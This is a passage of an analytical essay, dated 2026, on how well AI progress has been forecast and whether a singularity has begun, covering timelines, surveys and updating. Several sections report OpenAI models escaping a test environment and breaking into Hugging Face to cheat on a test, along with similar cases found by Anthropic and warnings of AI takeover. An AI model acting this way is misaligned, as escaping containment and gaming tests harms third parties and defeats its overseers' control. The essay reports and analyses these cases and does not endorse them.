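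In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15. With a month of the year left, the figure is 27 hours. Her forecast has held up better than the panel's, and better than she had come to expect by March. She also expected Epoch AI's index to rise from 154 to 169, and it has reached 174. At the growth rate she used, the extra 5 points equal about four months of progress.

Forecasters can predict the trend on one set of tasks correctly and still misjudge how AI will do on others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an estimate of AI time horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected these horizons to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter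 than on METR's.

### Dates of events

People have been putting dates on human-level AI since the 1950s. Good's forecast that it would probably arrive in the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a range with four years left. In a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions. More than a third put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Because forecasters have kept placing AI about 20 years away for half a century, those dates contain almost no information about when it will arrive.

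Narrower events have often come earlier than forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but the tournament also asked about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for all four outcomes gives 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. The outcomes are not independent, because the same general progress lay behind all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake about the speed of AI than as four.

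A more recent forecast concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast when AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge announced his proof with Claude 14 months after the survey closed.

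Part of the panel's error may have come from the wording. Some who gave low answers pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so they were partly forecasting when the prize would be awarded. Others said that AI could apply known techniques but that these problems needed deep new concepts. A separate question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When AI will solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), has much stricter terms. It requires an AI system working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would not count because he steered the search for it. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

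Leaders in the field have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions and had settled five by September. Only the Olympiad medal prediction had come true on time. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and three predictions for 2025: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so the score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

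In these examples, the events that happened earlier than forecast involved tasks whose answers a program or a jury can check. Those that happened later than forecast depended on hospitals and employers changing how they work, or on AI being good at everything at once. There are too few cases to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the difference between METR's results on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgement.

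Forecasts of vague events are also hard to grade. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents in 2025 as a miss. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rate as fairly accurate their own claim that coding AIs would function more like employees in 2025.

### Revenue, risk and public opinion

The AI Digest survey also covered effects outside the laboratory, which the same 421 people predicted much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total in December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This outdated figure explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue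 to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The respondents thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The respondents were mostly worried about AI themselves, and they overestimated how much other people would worry about it and underestimated how much they would pay for it. Cotra made both mistakes too, despite coming third.

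Four questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance for autonomy, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that level rose too. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people with little training. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

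The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines all three kinds of forecast in one story about AI taking over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, judged in February 2026 that progress on the measurable parts was about 65% as fast as predicted, so something due after 20 months would take about 31. They later raised this estimate to 75%. SWE-bench Verified scores reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up programmers much less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because its estimate of the speed-up at the start was too high.

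Forecasts of AI's larger effects will take longer to check. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Nobody can grade these forecasts until 2040, and people may disagree about the grades even then.

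### Timelines that lengthened, then shortened

Forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level, known as timelines, swung during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. At the start of the year, after new reasoning models had impressed people, the Metaculus forecast for strong general AI was July 2031. By January 2026, it had slipped 28 months to November 2033.

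AI progress sped up in 2026, as measured by Epoch AI's index and METR's task time horizon, although many forecasters had expected it to slow. They had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them good at messier work, such as booking a flight, but it mostly had not. In addition, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and developers could not keep increasing that time at the same rate.

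By February, after a run of strong coding models, timelines were shortening again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their reasons included METR's newer data and how impressive Kokotajlo had found Claude Opus 4.6. In August, however, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

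The largest revision came less than three months later, after METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They wrote that, on this measure, reality was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario two of them had graded as too fast in February.

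METR's surprise depends on its central estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, which would leave a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many people now revising their forecast dates should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

### What the November forecasts refer to

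The AI Futures Project's forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. They see a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

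Cotra reached a similar date by a different route. Suppose that better methods and more computing power each used to supply half of AI progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For the total to go twice as fast, methods must then improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which the two matter equally:

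speed of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Tripling the speed without extra computing power takes nine (3²) times as much labour. She raises the factor to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI speeds up the researchers who build the next AI and this keeps compounding. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it depends heavily on its starting point. With METR's low figure of 1.3 instead of 2, the same steps require 2.6 times as much labour, and with its high figure of 3 they require 25 times as much. In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2026.

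Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks on the situation in November and discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano said AI is on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Someone could share his warning about a takeover and still think one that soon is unlikely. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

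The median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050 among the LEAP experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates are for when more than half of the panel will agree that a qualifying system exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

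| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, as in the first row | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
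| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's forecast is even later than the date 2050 suggests, because that date assumes the event will happen this century, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of the event by 2050 and about a 20% chance by 2039.

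Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions, since an AI could take over AI research and still be a poor lawyer. The panel's date also includes a tracking lag, the time most of its members would take to notice and accept what AI can do. But a system that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would meet the panel's standard of ability, and it is hard to see why bringing it to market and recognising it would take decades. Most of the remaining gap is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered six months before METR's report, so some of its members may since have changed their minds.

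Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term from several of the company's statements before the forecast could be tested, and judged it unlikely to come true.

### One year ahead and ten

One-year forecasts of AI test scores have not become less accurate as AI progress sped up. In 2021, professionals predicting MATH scores less than a year ahead were off by a factor of four. The much larger group predicting 2025 scores missed by a quarter of the change, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 is so far within about 15% on a quantity that grew more than fivefold. However, the forecasters and tests were different, and the later forecasters could learn from the earlier surprises. Forecasters in both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress over three or four years.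 A revenue forecast made by tripling the survey's outdated figure was off by at least a factor of two, even one year ahead.

The forecasts for 2027 are for about a year ahead, and measured trends have recently been a usable guide over that span. But the forecasts also involve inferring an event from a trend, in this case inferring from scores and reported speed-ups that a company will no longer want its human researchers. Nobody has a record of making that inference correctly. Accuracy on short-term questions also does not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions that have come due and their views on humanity's risks by 2100.

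## Whether the singularity has begun, and whether society becomes unpredictable

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 still place the decisive change in the future, but several heads of AI companies say it has already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

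### What the claims refer to

Vinge's school uses the event horizon as an image for a limit on foresight, but Altman went on to make dated forecasts. He thought 2026 would probably bring AI systems that can work out new insights, as it has in mathematics, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do real-world tasks. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. His essay is mostly about accelerating change. He wrote that progress always looks steep ahead and flat behind but is really "one smooth curve". If so, the curve's shape is no reason to date the crossing of the event horizon to 2025, because an exponential has no special point.

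On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, as a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). His evidence was that AI is growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data. That supports a claim about faster change, but it doesn't show that people can no longer see ahead, since steady exponential growth is relatively easy to forecast. At the end of the month, Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another. Ma (2026) points out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts. Even if agents wrote them all, they would be exchanging messages, not designing better AI. According to Electrek (2026), Musk had predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025 and later moved the date to 2026.

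Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that to him the word "means the era that we're in", and he cited useful agents, better coding and faster work in parts of science. This evidence fits his definition, but with a definition that loose, his claim could hardly turn out to be false. He still made predictions about the future rather than claiming that it had become impossible to foresee. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he predicted that artificial general intelligence could arrive in four years or sooner. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June, he said he expected that in ten years people would recognise this period as the foothills.

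Altman went further on a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Reporters interpreted the remark differently. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean that AI surpasses humans.

Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other advances. The break-in bears on prediction because OpenAI's researchers knew what the models were trying to achieve but did not foresee how they would do it, much as a weak chess player knows that a strong opponent is trying to win but can't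 predict the moves. It isn't evidence of self-improvement. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still working on a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk adding that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but chess programs were superhuman at one thing decades ago, and Good's definition required a machine to surpass people at everything intellectual.

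The claims from November rest mainly on mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) conceded that a "post-human Singularity" had not arrived but said that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It cited ten days of results, including the Riemann proof, rival proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI in complexity theory, and a proposed theory of quantum gravity that physicists dispute. These results show that some kinds of research have become much faster. They would be evidence of an intelligence explosion only if they also helped to build better AI. Bauschard (2026) argues in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that some new results do.

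One of Bauschard's examples is an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the basic operation of AI models. The work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as a power of *n*, and the proof lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. This power leaves out fixed overheads, which made the earlier record-holding methods useless for matrices of any practical size. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is much more direct evidence that AI is helping to build better AI.

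*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) gives another reason to take the claims seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago sceptics in his field said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. By September 2026, he writes, these things had happened. Those sceptics should change their minds, but the same history counts against the idea that the future has become unpredictable, because people had named the signs two decades ahead.

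### The rebuttal from Sydney

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman six days after the podcast, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They write that "singularity" has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. But Vinge did not require self-improvement, and Sandberg had counted nine meanings of the term by 2009. Riemer and Peter argue that current AI neither improves itself nor surpasses people, but they don't test whether people can still predict what happens.

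Riemer and Peter's first premise is that a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is right, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require a model to change while it runs. In Good's argument, a machine only has to design a better one, and it can do that without changing itself. Evolution has produced cleverer animals although no animal edits its own genes. Riemer and Peter grant that AI already generates training data and writes code for the systems around a model, and a year earlier Fortune (2025) had reported on research into AI that modifies its own code. Their heading "Today's AI cannot make itself smarter" is true of a single running model but misleading about a company's series of models.

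Their claim that people start every round of improvement is better supported. In August, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic similarly found that AI was speeding up the improvement cycle, but that people still had to keep it going.

Riemer and Peter also argue that AI has no goals of its own, because people have to supply them. But an intelligence explosion could happen with a goal that people supplied, such as training a better model. If anything, knowing the goal would make the outcome easier to predict.

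Their last premise is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. But Good's definition requires a separate comparison for each activity, not a common scale. One runner can beat another at every distance even if nobody can express running ability as a single number.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues better for the same conclusion by considering several definitions. He points out that people can still switch AI off and have not merged with it. By his count, it could do at most two of ten things that a system as good as the best humans should manage. On the definition based on prediction, he says only that he doesn't think people have lost sight of the future yet, and he cites an entrepreneur's post.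 Predictions of test scores a year ahead have held up fairly well, which is better support for his view.

### How strong the loop is

Even if AI has begun to improve AI, an intelligence explosion requires a self-improvement loop that can sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. On a simple reading, each improvement to AI now leads to only a tenth to a fifth of another, and it would have to lead to at least one. A gain of 10 points would then bring 1 or 2 more, then another 0.1 or 0.4, and the total would level off at about 11 or 12.5. Progress could still be very fast, as Naam expects, but only while people kept supplying money, chips and effort.

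In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability produces a smaller increase in speed, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and there is no evidence yet that progress is accelerating. The last reason now looks weaker, because by November Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists whose analysis Smith also describes, accepted that progress had accelerated. They agree with Naam about resources, though. They find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's estimate is compatible with these findings, since a single doubling of the pace is not an explosion.

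Other writers expect the loop to get stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly, because in both fields people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice.

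This disagreement probably matters most. A program can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but choosing a worthwhile research question is harder to automate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Those results date from the summer, and better models could overturn them.

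A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement need not reach infinite ability on any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that reaching infinity in a finite time requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose instead that every new model takes three months to build, and that the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After a year, ability has grown 1,024-fold. If the pattern continued, ability would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite on every date.

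Smith suspects that the intelligence explosion is the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. Introducing Naam's essay in September, he suggested that the debate may not matter much in practice, because AI is already superhuman in many respects and "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not it explodes in 2027. The difference matters a lot to forecasters, because thirteen more years would give them time to find and correct their mistakes. But Smith is right that enormous change could come without an explosion, so ruling one out would not make society predictable.

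### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues give a different reason to think that much of the future remains foreseeable. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had set out this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They reject what they now call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and attribute it to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics.

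Alexandr Wang of Meta is a partial exception. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang expects models to be able to automate all of AI research. But Wang also calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and points to Meta's decision to delay one of its models for months.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose that finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut the first stage to a week, patients would wait about eight years instead of twelve. A forecaster who doesn't know how good AI will be at finding drugs in 2028 can still predict that few of the drugs it finds that year will be on sale before 2036.

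Even when AI's capabilities are well measured, its effect on jobs can be hard to predict. Suppose careful tests show that AI halves the labour needed to write a program, and the price of software also halves. If customers then buy 50% more software, the industry needs a quarter fewer programmers, but if they buy three times as much, it needs 50% more. The test results would be the same in both cases. In 2025, Altman expected the world to want a lot more software. Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now need more staff because of AI's costs and limitations, while others want to rehire people they had laid off.

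Slow institutions therefore limit how soon some effects can arrive, but they don't determine what those effects will be. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Even someone who had foreseen both technologies perfectly would have had to guess where governments would block them.

### Effects that need little adoption

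OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and they could do so whether or not Hugging Face had adopted them. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, writes that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar cases, or about one in 47,000. Such cases are rare, but a single break-in can do a lot of damage. Marcus objects that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, but a criminal could run a freely downloadable model without those safeguards. Slow institutions may make the damage worse, since the committees and budgets that delay a hospital's use of AI also delay its defences.

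Breaking encryption could have an even faster effect. In late November, according to Bauschard, Aaronson reported "very, very many rumors" that one or two AI labs had found a fast way to factor large numbers. No lab had confirmed the rumors. Much of the internet's security depends on factoring being hard, so anyone with such a method could break that security before any bank had changed its software.

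Share prices can also react before anyone adopts a technology, because they depend on expected profits. Suppose a company earns the same profit every year, and investors value future income at 5% less for each year they have to wait. If they come to believe that AI has a one-in-five chance of wiping out the business in ten years' time, the shares should fall by about 12% immediately, even if the investors are wrong. Knowing the AI models would not have been enough to foresee the share falls that followed Citrini's scenario, or the few days in November that Lichtenberg describes, when the Nasdaq lost its entire gain for 2026 and Jensen Huang resigned from the chip company Nvidia, then returned on the Monday morning.

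AI may also speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to make full use of electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings around the motors. A company can rent an AI agent over the internet, and the agent can write much of the software that connects it to the company's systems. Individuals need even less preparation. Moltbook's users let their agents read files, shop online and send messages. Ma reports that Karpathy found the wider effects of such large networks of agents hard to predict.

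Other delays are harder to shorten. Workers have to decide when to trust AI, as Axios points out, and they may want to see a record of results first. Some drug trials are long because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs by computer simulation instead. If regulators accepted simulations in place of some trials, drugs found in 2028 might reach patients well before 2036, so a forecaster would have to predict the regulators' decision.

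## What follows for belief and for policy

A forecaster who can't predict whether regulators will accept simulated drug trials can still help a hospital plan for 2036 by estimating the chance that they will. When the prediction horizon is short, a narrow forecast will probably be wrong, so the forecast should cover a wider range of outcomes. Refusing to forecast doesn't help, because people have to act anyway, and their actions imply a probability even if they don't state one.

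Suppose a government agency could spend £1 million on a safeguard that would prevent an AI-assisted attack costing £20 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 20, or 5%. An official who thinks the attack is too unpredictable to put a number on still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and so acts as if the chance were above or below 5%. An estimate of 10% to 60% is very wide, but it justifies buying because the whole range is above 5%. An estimate of 1% to 30% doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that better evidence may be worth paying for.

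A forecast range can also be too wide. A range that covers every possible outcome can't be wrong, but it is useless. Recent median forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead have been close enough to the actual results to rule out many possible scores.

### Fog and canyons

The unpredictability of AI's future does not by itself show how worried to be, though some people conclude from it that AI is dangerous and others that worrying is pointless. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 90% chance and another gives it 1%. Because the subject is so unfamiliar, both decide to give their own reasoning only half the weight and to give the other half to a default estimate of 20%. The same doubt lowers the first forecaster's estimate to 55% and raises the second's to 10.5%. Both results depend heavily on the 20%, which has to be based on something other than that doubt.

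The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. "You need to stop the car!" he writes, in a passage he repeats in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His conclusion depends on the canyon at least as much as on the fog, because a driver in equally thick fog on an empty salt flat could keep going.

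An argument for alarm therefore needs evidence that something dangerous is near. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers some in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He starts from the models that broke into Hugging Face, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He may be wrong, but his claim is about particular abilities by a particular date, so people can check it by September 2027. An argument for calm needs the same kind of support, such as evidence that safeguards would stop such an attack.

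### Revising before the evidence arrives

Anyone who expects next year's AI to change their mind should let that expectation count now. Like the doctor waiting for a trial result, a forecaster can expect to change an estimate, but not in a known direction on average. For evidence *E* that may or may not appear,

probability now = P(*E*) × (probability after *E*) + P(not *E*) × (probability after no *E*)

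Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. Asked about next year, the forecaster sees a three-in-four chance that new models will be impressive, which would raise the estimate to 50%, and a one-in-four chance that they will disappoint, which would lower it to 10%. The average is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

Given the forecaster's own beliefs, the estimate should already be about 40%. To keep it at 20%, they would have to give the impressive models only a one-in-four chance, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Either answer is consistent, but it is inconsistent to say 20% now while expecting to say 40% next year.

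The rule concerns the average revision, so a forecaster may still know whether a belief is more likely to rise or fall. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an essay about the apparent slowing of gains from pretraining, compares the rule to Newton's third law, in that the absence of some evidence should lower a belief by as much as its presence would raise it. The two amounts are equal only when the evidence is as likely to appear as not. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a developer's next model will set a record, and the record would raise some belief by 2 points, then a failure to set one should lower it by 18, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. People who expect constant progress should therefore change their beliefs very little after another record but a lot after a year without one.

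Pretraining has since given them reasons both to lower and to raise their expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses figures that OpenAI published in November for its own models. They show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measurement may account for the curve's shape, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Someone who lowered their expectations of AI because pretraining had stalled had a reason to do so, and by the same reasoning should have raised them once it recovered.

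Forecasters can also check their own records for breaches of the rule. If revisions of similar size are equally likely to go either way, eight in a row will go the same way about once in 128 times. A run that long suggests the forecaster has been waiting for proof of what they already half expected.

### How to date a belief

Beliefs about AI are easier to revise if people record which model and settings each belief is about, the month of the test, and whether the result is a lower bound, meaning that AI can do at least this much. The table lists these details for three results from earlier sections.

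| Undated belief | Dated version | Lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do several days of programming by itself | In November 2026, the best public model completed half of METR's checkable tasks that take skilled people 27 hours | Yes. Later models can presumably do at least as much |
| AI slows programmers down | In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 | No. It describes those tools and those developers |
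| AI is bad at judging arguments | In METR's November 2026 update, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did | No. Each stronger model needs a new test |

The 27 hours is a lower bound even for November itself, because developers had stronger models that they hadn't released.

The record should also state which capability scale it uses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, based on Anthropic's internal scoring. On Epoch AI's index, the same improvement is about 18 points instead of 22, a difference equal to more than three months of recent progress.

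Dating a belief also helps people work out when to check it again. Someone who can tolerate a twofold error and expects the task time horizon to double every 3.6 months would need a new figure by early March 2027. A belief about who was ahead in November 2026 doesn't need to be checked again unless someone uses it to describe the present.

### Trusting people who know more

Few people can test a frontier model thoroughly, and hardly anyone outside the companies can test an undisclosed one, so most beliefs about AI rest on what others have reported. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if Ann has good reasons to believe that Ben has good reasons for a claim, she can reasonably believe it too, even if she doesn't know Ben's reasons and couldn't follow them. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could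 have done the whole experiment alone. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, even the paper's authors wouldn't know its result. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

Ann's trust is reasonable if Ben is competent, honest and in a position to know. She may be unable to judge his arguments, but Hardwig noted that she can still ask whether he gains from being believed, whether admitting a mistake would damage his standing, and whether he is protecting colleagues. Questioning an expert's motives is one of the few checks available to an outsider, although in most debates it is a fallacy to attack the speaker instead of the argument.

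A commercial motive makes a developer's statement weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's research has sped up. If the developer would announce a speed-up 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there wasn't, its announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If outside checks cut the rate of false announcements from 60% to 10%, the announcement should raise the estimate to 90%.

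It isn't obvious whether Anthropic gains from evidence that its models are improving quickly, since such evidence may attract regulators as well as investors. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Someone could accept this objection to giving Amodei authority while believing everything he says about the risks.

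Secrecy causes a different problem. Hardwig's physicists published their paper, so other physicists could look for mistakes on behalf of readers who couldn't. Outside experts have seen only a redacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) stresses in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that the redacted report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Readers can still rely on METR's record and its willingness to criticise the company, but they have to trust METR instead of the whole field they would normally trust.

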